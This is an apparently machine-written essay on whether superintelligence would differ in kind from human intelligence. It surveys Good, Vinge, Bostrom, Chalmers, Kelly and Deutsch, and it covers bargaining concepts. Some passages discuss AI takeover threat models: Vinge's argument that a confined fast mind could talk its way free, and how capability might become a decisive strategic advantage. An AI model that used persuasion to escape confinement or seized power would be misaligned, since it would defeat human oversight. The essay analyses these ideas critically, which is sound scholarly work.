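# Whether superintelligence would differ in kind from human ability, and what follows for power and bargaining

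## What would it mean for an intelligence to differ in kind from ours?

In *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because it excels in only one domain. Bostrom leaves open what a superintelligence would consist of and whether it would be conscious.

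Some writers hold that a superintelligence would be outside the human range altogether, not merely very capable, so people could not rely on what they know about politics, deterrence and negotiation to live alongside it. They argue that such a mind is possible, that its intelligence would give it overwhelming power, and that ordinary bargaining fails against that much power. Much of this argument depends on what "outside the human range" means, and the phrase has at least four meanings that are easy to confuse.

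### From Good to Bostrom

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. His argument doesn't require a difference in kind, only that each machine be a somewhat better designer than the one before.

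Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued much more strongly for a break with all earlier experience. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He wrote that at that point "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He also did not believe the machine would be the docile helper Good described, and wrote that it would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

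Vinge also split the idea in two. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-like mind running very fast. "Strong superhumanity" is something beyond that, which he admitted was hard to define precisely. He offered a thought experiment instead, asking whether a dog's mind run at enormous speed would produce a single human insight in a thousand years of dog life. He clearly expected the answer to be no, though he allowed that rewiring the dog's mind first might change the result. An early mailing-list *FAQ* on superintelligence used the same example but said only that "some people think" a mind could exist that no human brain could match at any speed. That caution seems right, because the example shows that speed does not always make up for design, but not whether human minds have a similar ceiling.

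In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. By 2014 he had separated wisdom from intelligence. He said an organisation could be superintelligent and still get a few of the largest questions entirely wrong, for instance by neglecting the risk of its own destruction.

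### Bostrom's three forms

The 2014 book distinguishes superintelligence by speed, by numbers and by quality.

A *speed superintelligence* does all that a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's example, quoted at length in *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024), is a whole brain emulation running on fast hardware. Such an emulation is a computer model of a brain, detailed enough to think as the brain does. At ten thousand times biological speed, it would write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The outside world would seem to it almost to stand still. At the lower speed, a teacup falling one metre would seem to take about seventy-five minutes to reach the carpet, though Bostrom says several hours.

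A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any present system across many very general domains. An example is MegaEarth, an imaginary planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once.

Readers disputed that sum in the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter. One pointed out that the world now has far more trained composers than eighteenth-century Vienna had, but not a thousand Mozarts. By his own count, significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and he blamed the way science spreads and recognises results. Another reader answered that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. The count was unpublished,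 so it is weak evidence, but the disagreement matters because a better organised collective would avoid a slowdown caused by bad organisation, while a superintelligence of any form would still face one caused by a lack of easy discoveries.

A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and far more intelligent in how it thinks, apart from any gain from speed or number of minds. Bostrom compares the gap with the one between humans and chimpanzees, and also with a difference among humans. People with congenital amusia cannot hum or recognise a simple tune, though most of their other abilities are normal. A thousand of them working together would presumably still not recognise the tune. Bostrom infers that ordinary adults have specialised talents that general brainpower does not supply, and that there may be further talents which no human has. He had already guessed in an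 earlier essay, *Superintelligence* (2009), that such "qualitative" advantages might matter more than processing speed and memory, though he conceded that they are harder to predict.

*Superintelligence 5*, the reading-group guide, compares these forms to ways of being a better baker. A baker can bake a cake faster, bake more cakes or bake better cakes. Similarly, a mind can do the same intelligent things faster or do things that are more intelligent, and the guide treats numbers mostly as a means to one or the other. Speed and numbers give more of what humans already have, perhaps enormously more, so quality is the more likely source of a difference in kind.

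On Bostrom's account, even superintelligence of the quality form would not be in a wholly separate class from humans. He distinguishes what a mind can do as it stands (its direct reach) from what it could do after building other minds and technologies (its indirect reach). Each form of superintelligence could in time build the other two, so all three have the same indirect reach. Present-day humanity has it too, if it can eventually create any of the three.

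A more basic objection is that "smarter" has no single meaning. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay that breaks Bostrom's case into separate premises, finds the biggest problem in his treatment of what intelligence is. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft book chapter, makes a similar objection using animal minds. Caterpillars, bats and chimpanzees have very different abilities, each suited to the animal's way of life, and the chapter argues that these abilities vary along many dimensions rather than on a single scale. Anyone who predicts a superintelligence should therefore say in what respect it would be superior.

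The demand is fair, but it weakens the notion of quality more than Bostrom's basic definition. An athlete who wins every event of a decathlon is the best under any scoring rule, and an intellect that beats humans in virtually every domain can likewise be ranked above us without a common scale. A machine that is far ahead in most domains and behind in several is harder to rank, because whether it is "above" us depends on which domains count.

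### Four senses of "different in kind"

Here, a difference in kind means a gap that more time, more people or better tools would not close. People use the term for four different claims, only some of which strictly fit this definition.

*Beyond computation.* The machine computes something that humans cannot compute even in principle. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no computer program can solve certain problems, such as determining for every program whether it will eventually stop. A mind that could solve this problem would differ absolutely from ours, but none of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence could solve it. He grants in a note that an average person with unlimited paper and time could carry out any computation that a superintelligence could. He does not think this weakens his argument much, because a person able to follow the steps might still never have come up with general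 relativity.

*Beyond practical time.* The machine does what humans cannot do in any realistic time. More time would close this gap, so strictly it is one of degree, but humans could not close it in practice if they needed ten thousand years. The million-fold emulation is an example. A person could have had each of its thoughts, but nobody could check a single day of its work in a lifetime.

*Beyond human concepts.* An intelligence of this kind would think with ideas that humans cannot grasp. Bostrom suspects that some problems have parts so interdependent that nobody can solve them piece by piece, and that they may require ways of representing the world that are too deep or complicated for present humans. He mentions the slow progress of philosophy as a possible sign of this. He cannot list all these problems, and he suggests that even conceiving of some may take a better brain than ours.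 That may be true, but our inability to list such problems isn't evidence that they exist, since we would be equally unable to list them if there were none.

*Beyond resistance.* In this sense, a machine differs in kind if it wins so reliably that human resistance makes no difference. This claim concerns only the outcome of a contest, not what goes on inside the winner. Anyone making it also has to specify the contest's rules, what each side brings and what each side is free to do.

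A pocket calculator can be beyond resistance in a contest without meeting any of the other descriptions. It will always beat a person with a pencil at multiplying two eight-digit numbers, because it finishes at once while the person must do sixty-four small multiplications and a long addition. But the person can compute the same answer in a few minutes, using concepts any schoolchild has. The calculator's victory also depends heavily on the terms of the contest. A person with a second calculator would roughly draw, and a person free to do something other than arithmetic could disable the calculator by removing its battery.

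An intelligence could also differ in kind from ours without being powerful. Suppose a box could solve Turing's halting problem for any program, but took only one query a day and did nothing else. It would have an ability no human mind could match, but it would have little power because anyone could unplug it.

### Mind, power, bargaining

The calculator and the box matter because the three-step argument uses "different in kind" in more than one sense. The *mind* step usually relies on the idea of concepts we cannot grasp, which Vinge's dog illustrates. The *power* step needs a mind that wins against resistance in the world at large. Moving from one to the other without further argument assumes what the power step was supposed to prove. The claim that our models must be discarded also needs further argument, since a weak chess player who cannot follow a grandmaster's reasoning can still correctly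 predict who will win.

Each step can fail while the others hold.

Even if the mind step fails, and no machine ever has an idea that people could not in time understand, machines may still gain great power. Vinge's own argument against keeping a superhuman machine in confinement requires only a fast human-like mind. He pictures a prisoner whose captors think a million times more slowly, so that a year for the prisoner is about half a minute for them. The prisoner has years to work out "helpful advice" that would also set him free. The argument has a gap, since captors who ignore the advice get no help but do no harm.

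The mind step could hold while the power step fails. A machine might have mathematical ideas that no human can follow and still depend on people for electricity, repairs and experiments that it cannot speed up. Bostrom reasons that a superintelligence would by definition be much better than we are at inventing, and he expects it to be extremely effective at strategy and persuasion. These are capabilities, or what a system can do on tasks it is given. Power is the ability to change the world in the direction one wants, even against resistance. Inferring power from capability requires further premises, especially if that power means a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world.

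The bargaining step can also fail on its own. A machine able to crush human resistance might still lose less by making a deal than by fighting. Or its goals might give weight to what humans want, which is what *alignment* means here. Vinge attributes to Good a "Meta-Golden Rule" of treating your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. Vinge thought the idea wonderful and paradoxical, and noted that most of his friends did not believe it because it is hard to say what the stronger party gains by following it.

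A few bargaining terms help in asking what the stronger party gains, and a dispute between a mine owner and the miners can illustrate them.

- The *disagreement point* is what each party ends up with if they reach no agreement. For the owner that is an idle mine and for the miners it is strike pay, and neither will knowingly accept a deal worth less to them than that.
- *Leverage* is what a party can withhold from the other, or the cost it can impose on it, if they do not agree. The miners' leverage is their labour, and it shrinks when the owner can hire replacements.
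- *Commitment* means binding oneself now to keep a promise or carry out a threat later, when doing so no longer pays. Without it the two sides may face a *commitment problem*: a deal that both would prefer fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it.
- *Deterrence* is preventing an act by a credible threat to make it cost more than it gains. The miners deter dismissals only if the owner believes that they would really strike again.

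In these terms, bargaining with a superintelligence could fail in two ways. The machine might be able to take what it wants, making its disagreement point so good that humans could offer nothing to improve on it. Or a deal might suit both sides but not last. For example, people who run the power stations have leverage over a machine that needs electricity, but they lose it once the machine's own robots can do the work. From then on, they can rely on the machine's earlier promises only as far as it is committed to keeping them.

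## Is there room for minds far above the human range?

The mind step of the argument claims that a mind far above the human range is possible. Nobody can study such a mind directly, so writers who accept the claim argue from evidence about chimpanzees, the differences among people, computer hardware, and the way engineers improve their designs.

### Chimpanzees and culture

One popular argument runs as follows:

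1. Human and chimpanzee brains differ little in design.
2. Humans achieve enormously more than chimpanzees.
3. A small change in brain design can therefore bring an enormous gain in achievement.
4. Nothing suggests that the human brain is the last design to allow such a gain.
5. Another small change might therefore produce a mind as far above ours as ours is above a chimpanzee's.

The online essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* calls the comparison "pretty compelling" because humans are a bit like chimpanzees but substantially smarter, and now control chimpanzees' future.

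The third step involves crediting the brain with everything humans have achieved, but much of that came from elsewhere. People with brains like ours lived for tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed or wrote. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that our lead over other animals comes mostly from cumulative culture. People copy skills from one another, improve them a little and pass them on, and large, well-connected groups do this better than small ones. He describes European explorers who, with brains no worse than the locals', starved in places where inherited know-how had kept local people alive for generations.

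Vinding (2020) argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that the gap in understanding and technology between modern humans and chimpanzees is a "zero-to-one difference", which can happen only once. Humans have symbolic language and cumulative culture, and chimpanzees have next to nothing of either. An AI that learns from human writing starts with both. It might use them far better than we do, but it cannot repeat the step of getting them for the first time.

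Nobody has settled how much of the gap each factor explains. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, treats this as an open problem in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asks how much of the gap comes from humans being individually smarter and how much comes from a one-time gain when they started to accumulate knowledge.

The cultural account is compatible with part of the original argument. Some change in our ancestors' brains made cumulative culture possible, and if that change was small, it still had enormous consequences, though slowly and only with many people involved. We can only guess whether another threshold like this exists. If human success comes from many minds pooling what they learn, machines that can copy skills directly to one another should be very good at pooling knowledge. That would be closer to Bostrom's collective superintelligence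 than to his quality superintelligence, and so closer to a difference of degree.

### Einstein and the mouse

Yudkowsky makes a related argument with a drawing in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). He writes that in everyday life people picture intelligence as a line from the village idiot to Einstein. His own line begins with a mouse and a chimpanzee, puts the village idiot and Einstein close together a little further on, and continues far to the right. He puts the two close together because they have the same brain parts, such as a prefrontal cortex and a cerebellum, with perhaps some minor genetic differences. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006, he said that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

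The drawing fits badly with the chimpanzee argument, which needs the human brain to be only slightly different from the chimpanzee's. The drawing places the two much farther apart than any two people. Both could be true if the space of possible brain designs is vast, but nobody has a unit for measuring that space. We also can't infer what lies to the right of Einstein from the crowding on the left of the line. Yudkowsky fills that stretch with planet-sized brains from science fiction, and admits that this is the fallacy of "generalization from fictional evidence".

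The left side of the drawing has problems too. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, denies that similar brains imply a narrow range of ability. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, although some can go hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. A slow one may only have a broken fuel tank that takes an afternoon to fix, but someone building a car from scratch who has reached two miles an hour is still far from having a rocket car. Similarly, a genius may have an intact copy of a design that other people carry in damaged form, because harmful mutations arise in every generation. In the comments under her post, Grace agreed that AI far beyond human abilities is likely, but she did not see how the argument from similar brains showed it.

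People differ a lot in what they get done. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 finding that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored nothing and one entrant scored 100. According to the same page, these gaps may partly reflect training or persistence.

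### How long machines took to cross the human range

If the human range were a narrow band, improving machines should have passed through it quickly. AI Impacts, a research group, checked this by estimating when machines reached beginner level at a task and when they overtook the best people. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) give these estimates for two board games. Grace also estimated these dates for English draughts (checkers), and Korzekwa (2020) did so for the video game StarCraft.

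| Game | Beginner level | Above the best humans | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 |
| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38, at least 33 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 21 |

The early dates are rough, and AI Impacts elsewhere describes the StarCraft result as high professional level rather than superhuman. Even so, machines played within the human range for decades in each of these games.

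Outside games, the record is mixed. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) looked at a test in which programs label photographs. They took more than fourteen years to match an untrained person, then three more to match a trained one. For diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from images, automated systems began just below expert level but still took about ten years to reach it. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project on the same question, points out that researchers test some programs only against experts, so the lower part of the human range goes unmeasured. All these figures stop in 2020, before today's general-purpose models.

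Most of this concerns how wide the human range is, not how much room lies above it, but the chess figures bear on both. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, a beginner has about 800 points and the highest human rating on record in 2020 was 2882. The program Rybka passed the human maximum in 2006 with 2902, nine years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match. By July 2020 the best program stood at 3558. Programs gained about 43 points a year within the human range and about 47 a year above it, so their rate of progress barely changed when they passed the human maximum.

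A player with a 400-point Elo lead can expect to score ten points for every one the opponent scores. By that formula, the best human would score about 2 percent of the points against the best program of 2020. The figure is approximate because programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs.

In draughts, by contrast, researchers proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so no intelligence, however great, could beat a player who makes no mistakes. A cleverer program could still set better traps for weak opponents. The room above the human range depends on the task, and you can't tell from being the best at a task whether the limit is close.

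In *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander tries to reconcile these records with Yudkowsky's drawing. He suggests that humans may be so far beyond other animals that even the variation among humans is large. On an imaginary scale for all animals, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. He looks for support in the encephalization quotient, a measure that relates brain size to body size: 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The gap between mice and chimpanzees is larger than the gap between chimpanzees and humans as a ratio (five times against three) but smaller as a difference (2 points against 5). The measure therefore cannot settle whether the human range is wide or narrow.

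If Alexander's suggestion is right, evolution produced a huge gain in intelligence in a short time. That would suggest intelligence is easy to scale up once the basic design exists, which supports the case for minds far above ours. He compares intelligence to a hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding hydrogen. He notes that the comparison doesn't match the AI progress he had seen, where building a better chess engine or self-driving car took a lot of work.

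### Faster and bigger hardware

Bostrom begins his case that minds could far exceed the human range by comparing the brain's parts with a computer's. In his 2014 book he puts the peak speed of a neuron at about 200 firings a second and that of a microprocessor at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, while processors can communicate by light, at 300 million metres a second.

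Signal speed also limits how large a mind can be. If two parts of a brain must exchange a message and a reply within ten milliseconds, they can be at most 60 centimetres apart. If the signals travelled at the speed of light, the parts could be 1,500 kilometres apart. A machine mind could therefore be far larger than a human brain and still work as one unit.

These numbers are evidence of room for greater minds only if the right program running on the faster parts would think, and if thinking would improve with speed or size. The ratio of ten million is not a ratio of thinking speeds, because a neuron's firing and a processor's cycle are different amounts of work. A firing neuron combines signals from thousands of others, and the brain has tens of billions of neurons working at once. Speed alone would also not give a machine better ideas, as Vinge's accelerated dog illustrates.

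Increasing a mind's size may improve it more than increasing its speed. A contributor to an online debate reproduced by Econlib argues that human intelligence varies with brain size and with the number of neurons devoted to particular tasks, so ten times as many neurons would make a mind much more intelligent than any person observed. This extrapolates far beyond the data, since human brains differ in volume by much less than a factor of ten, and the trend might flatten. The hardware figures make a very fast mind plausible if anyone can build a human-like one at all, but they are weaker evidence for a mind of higher quality.

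### From AI to AI++

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turns Good's idea of an intelligence explosion into a formal argument. He uses *AI* for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and *AI+* for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. *AI++*, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

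1. There will be AI before long, meaning within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, meaning within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, again within decades.

It follows that there will be AI++. Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to continue.

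Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, and people should eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it too, and faster.

The second premise depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that its users can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Programmers can improve almost any program, and researchers can improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because parents cannot easily improve the process to have more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar limit, since a perfect copy of a human brain is only as intelligent as the human.

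The third premise repeats the second step many times. Chalmers identifies the crucial assumption here as the *proportionality thesis*, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose that people build a machine 10 percent more intelligent than themselves. By the thesis, this machine can build one 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and so on. After *n* generations, intelligence is 1.1 to the power *n* times the human level, which passes one hundred times at the forty-ninth generation.

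Without the thesis, the series can level off. Chalmers gives the example of a 10 percent gain that allows only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Compounded, these gains never exceed about 21 percent in total, so the series would never reach AI++ even though every machine would be smarter than its maker.

Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he thinks increasing returns are at least as likely. He suggests that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing helped invent the computer, while an average person would have invented nothing important. This example is doubtful for the same reason as the chimpanzee argument, since Turing relied on mathematics that others had built up over generations.

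Evidence on the other side comes from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, an advocate of the intelligence explosion. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly asked him for proof that AI improves exponentially. Kurzweil answered that each additional level of ability takes an exponential improvement in computation and algorithmic complexity. If so, steady progress requires people or machines to increase their inputs ever faster.

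The history of chess programs shows how hard it is to tell whether returns diminish. Their Elo ratings rose at a roughly constant rate over decades in which computers became exponentially faster, which looks like diminishing returns. But every 400-point gain multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so the same programs improved exponentially when measured by those odds. Chalmers acknowledges that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore limits it to measures that match our intuitive idea of intelligence.

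Kelly also asks what evidence there is that the limit of intelligence "is not us". Chalmers argues that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to come close to an upper limit just recently. In chess, at least, human skill was not the limit, since programs now play better than people. Neither point establishes how far above the human range minds could go, or whether machines could get there by improving themselves. Chalmers expects the most likely obstacles to be motivational, with people or machines deciding not to build successors.

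Each step in his argument is a difference of degree, but many such steps could add up to a gap that nobody at the bottom could close. That would be a difference in kind in the sense used here.

### More than one scale

Kelly's main objection is that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. A squirrel, for example, can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do. He also argues that every engineering design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything cannot do each thing as well as a specialist. Two centuries after the industrial revolution, no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. He expects AI to be "extra-human" rather than superhuman.

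Kelly's objection cannot rule out superintelligence without the trade-offs, as the decathlon example showed, and even the trade-offs are not enough. A general machine may well lose to specialised machines of the same size, but to be superintelligent it only has to outperform people. If it has far more hardware than a brain, it might give up much of its potential at each task and still beat every human. It could also consist of specialised parts and hand each task to the right one.

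Chalmers anticipated the objection and restated his argument so that it doesn't depend on a single measure of intelligence. The new version requires an ability *G*, such as programming, that machines can use to build systems with more of that ability. *G′* is the highest level of *G* that a system can build into another system. The argument assumes that people can build a machine with more *G* than they have, and that from then on *G′* grows at least in proportion to *G*. If the first machine has δ times the human level, where δ is greater than one, it can build a second with at least δ times its own level, and each later machine can do the same.

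An explosion in programming alone would matter little to most people. The argument therefore also depends on *G* being correlated with other abilities we care about, such as scientific reasoning or waging war, so that a large enough gain in *G* always brings some gain in them. Chalmers calls the strength of these correlations a substantive open question, and abilities that are correlated in humans may not be in machines.

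According to *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026), they probably will not. The paper defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and no formula for weighing them is uniquely best. One formula might score a system's intelligence at 3.56, and another, about equally plausible, might give a very different score.

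They call an intelligence *familiar* to the degree that it resembles ours, and expect AI to be *strange*, meaning superhuman at some tasks and subhuman at others. Even within one domain, a strange intelligence may combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make. An image classifier, for example, might mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. The philosophers cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that classifiers respond consistently to features of images that people cannot see. This error comes from a different way of processing the picture, much as optical illusions come from ours. So neither one absurd mistake nor a high IQ score shows how capable a system is in general.

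Such unevenness could also help explain why machines spent so long in the human range. Alexander had considered whether self-driving cars might be far better than people at some parts of driving and far worse at others, averaging out near human level. He still found it surprising that the average fell within the human range so often.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and predict that systems with this mixed profile are much more likely than a general superintelligence. They write that we will probably keep some strengths a machine lacks as long as its architecture differs from ours. This is the weakest part of their case, because a different architecture is a reason to expect uneven abilities, but not to expect the lowest of them to stay below ours. Developers look for weak spots and try to remove them. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence also allows humans to keep a few strengths.

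Strange intelligence counts as different in kind if people could not bridge the gap even with more time, many people and better tools. They can largely bridge it for the image classifiers, because researchers using computers found the features that the naked eye misses. Other strange minds might be harder to understand. Kelly's list of possible minds includes one that uses quantum computing and whose logic we cannot understand, which would be beyond human concepts if it existed. So someone who rejects the single scale can still accept a difference in kind. But such a mind might fail at things any child can do, and its opponents would look for those failures, so being beyond human concepts would not make it impossible to resist.

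## Could humans with time and tools understand whatever a superintelligence could?

If minds far above the human range are possible, people might still be able to follow their thinking, given enough time and good tools. One argument for this comes from the theory of computation:

1. Whatever a mind does when it thinks, a computer could reproduce it.
2. Every computation is a series of simple steps, such as reading a symbol, looking up a rule and writing another symbol.
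3. A person with enough time, pencils and paper can carry out each of those steps.
4. A person could therefore reproduce the thinking of any mind.

In 1936, Turing described machines modeled on a human clerk, each with a strip of paper and a fixed table of rules. He proved that a single *universal* machine can imitate any of the others once it has a description of that machine. Most computer scientists accept the unproven Church–Turing thesis, which holds that no computer of any design can compute something these machines cannot. If they are right, no mind can compute anything that a person with a pencil and enough paper and time could not.

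The argument assumes unlimited time. Suppose a superintelligence reaches a conclusion in 10^15 steps, or a million billion. A person doing one step a second, day and night, would need about 32 million years. Eight billion people could finish in a day and a half if they could divide the work evenly, but they cannot do so if each step depends on the one before. A computer doing a billion steps a second would finish in less than twelve days, but its owner would have followed none of the steps.

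### Humans as universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, makes a stronger claim, which credits people with more than the ability to calculate. He holds that humans are "universal explainers", able in principle to explain anything that anyone can explain. According to the *Physics Today* review of his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, explanations in his sense are conjectures about how the world is, and good ones are hard to alter without losing their power to explain.

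In the podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Patel asked Deutsch why he expects AIs to be no more fundamentally intelligent than people. Deutsch began with hardware, arguing that a brain can run any program, so its only limits are speed and memory, and people can extend both. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, he said, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

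The astronomer Martin Rees believes there may be ideas that people could not grasp at any speed. He points out that apes cannot comprehend quantum mechanics, and suggests that extraterrestrials might have brains adapted to concepts that no human could acquire. Deutsch replied that a specialised piece of brain can only be another computer. Since it exchanges electrical and chemical signals with the parts around it, he argued, an artificial device that sent the same signals would do the same job. A person who lacked the piece could therefore use the device instead.

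That may be true of an altered brain, but it doesn't settle what people can understand with the brains they have. Deutsch also told Patel that one could program an ape with a fully human intellect by making intricate changes to its neurons. If such changes count as help, apes can understand quantum mechanics with help, even though no living ape can follow any of it. A person who would need an addition to their brain to grasp an idea is in much the same position. Deutsch would answer that humans, unlike apes, already run the right software and only need more speed and memory.

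Patel doubted that all humans run it. He cited a literacy survey in which 21 to 24 percent of Americans scored at the lowest level, where people cannot total a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said that with so many people affected, the cause must be software, meaning what they have learned and want to learn. His relatives who were forced to migrate quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. Patel objected that identical twins who grow up in different families have very similar IQ scores. Deutsch suggested that parents might unknowingly respond to some shared trait that nobody has measured. He offered no evidence for this, so Patel's argument was stronger here. But humanity as a whole can understand an idea even if only some people can.

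Others who accept universality conclude that a superintelligence would differ from us only in degree. Like Vinding, they think the step to open-ended language can happen only once. In their view, a machine could think faster, hold more in mind and pursue many thoughts at once, but a person with enough time and technical help could learn anything it could.

A difference of degree may still be enormous. Someone who makes a mistake at one step in twenty will complete a hundred-step argument correctly about 0.6 percent of the time. At one mistake per million steps, the figure is 99.99 percent. People can narrow this gap by checking their work, but checking takes time, and they have to be able to recognize a mistake.

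### Carrying out steps and understanding them

The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a rulebook for answering questions in Chinese. He gives good answers by following the rules but understands none of them. A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, thinks a person working through a superintelligence's steps with pencil and paper is in the same situation, and that any understanding this produces belongs to the whole system of person, pencil and paper. The commenter adds that children in kindergarten could learn to manipulate the symbols of logic and then perform every operation in an advanced calculation without any idea why they were doing it.

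People can also understand things they cannot compute. Another commenter in the discussion mentions the Ackermann function, which takes two numbers and grows extremely fast. Its value for 4 and 2 has 19,729 digits, and its value for 5 and 5 is too large to write out in the observable universe. Mathematicians can still prove that the calculation always finishes and explain why the function grows so fast. Being able to execute a superintelligence's program is therefore poor evidence that anyone could understand its ideas.

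Limited working memory is a more serious obstacle to understanding a superintelligence's ideas. Bostrom (2014) says that people can hold only four or five chunks of information in mind at once, so an idea with hundreds of interlocking parts won't fit. Notation helps by packing many parts into one. A student who has learned to write a circle as x² + y² = r² can treat the whole curve as a single item. Software and teamwork help too. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis point out in *The end of science?* (2020) that no scientist could model the climate with an unaided brain, and that probably nobody understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, although the scientific community understands it collectively.

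Tools help people store information and calculate more than they help them notice connections. A library may hold two facts that together solve a problem, but someone has to suspect a connection before looking them both up. Two specialists who each know one of the facts have to talk to each other and recognize what is worth mentioning. A mind that held both facts at once might see the connection immediately. Software can search for such connections, and the better it gets at this, the more its users depend on a machine's insight instead of their own.

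One commenter in the online discussion adds that only a computer with infinite memory is truly universal. Any real mind has finite memory, which limits the theories it can entertain, so a limit of quantity amounts to a limit of quality. The commenter grants that AIs are finite too, though their limit may be higher. Books and computers raise the human limit a long way, but mostly for theories that people can take in piece by piece.

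### Cognitive closure

Some philosophers deny that humans are universal in any useful sense. Colin McGinn calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot enable it to grasp that property. His main example is whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. He believes that a natural explanation exists but that the human mind is not built to find it. He argues that people understand things by breaking them into parts and finding laws for how the parts combine, and that conscious states do not arise from parts of the brain in that way. Critics call this view "mysterianism", but in *Mysterianism Revisited*, McGinn (2014) protests that neither he nor the linguist Noam Chomsky meant anything spooky or unscientific.

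Chomsky separates *problems*, which people have not solved yet but could, from *mysteries*, which they never could. He considers it a truism of biology that mysteries exist (*Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, 2014). The genes that let us grow arms and legs also stop us from growing wings, and he expects our mental abilities to be limited in the same way. Rats never learn to run a maze whose solution depends on prime numbers, however long they train, because they lack the concept. By the same reasoning, a machine might understand things that are mysteries to humans, just as humans understand prime numbers.

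The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that the structure of any finite mind limits the thoughts it can have. That would apply to a superintelligence too. Humans and machines might each have ideas that the other couldn't, and Fodor's argument doesn't establish which would be more limited.

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object that McGinn mixes up two kinds of failure. People might be unable to find the true theory of something, or they might find it and be unable to make intuitive sense of it. McGinn claims the first, but his evidence is the bewilderment people feel when they think about consciousness, which supports only the second.

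We can reason correctly about something without grasping it intuitively. Probably nobody can picture a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. But each of its corners has four coordinates that are either 0 or 1, so it has 2⁴ = 16 corners. Four edges meet at each corner and each edge joins two corners, so it has 16 × 4 / 2 = 32 edges. Physicists also predict quantum experiments with great accuracy and still find the theory baffling. If a superintelligence gave us a theory like that, we could use and test it without ever finding it intuitive.

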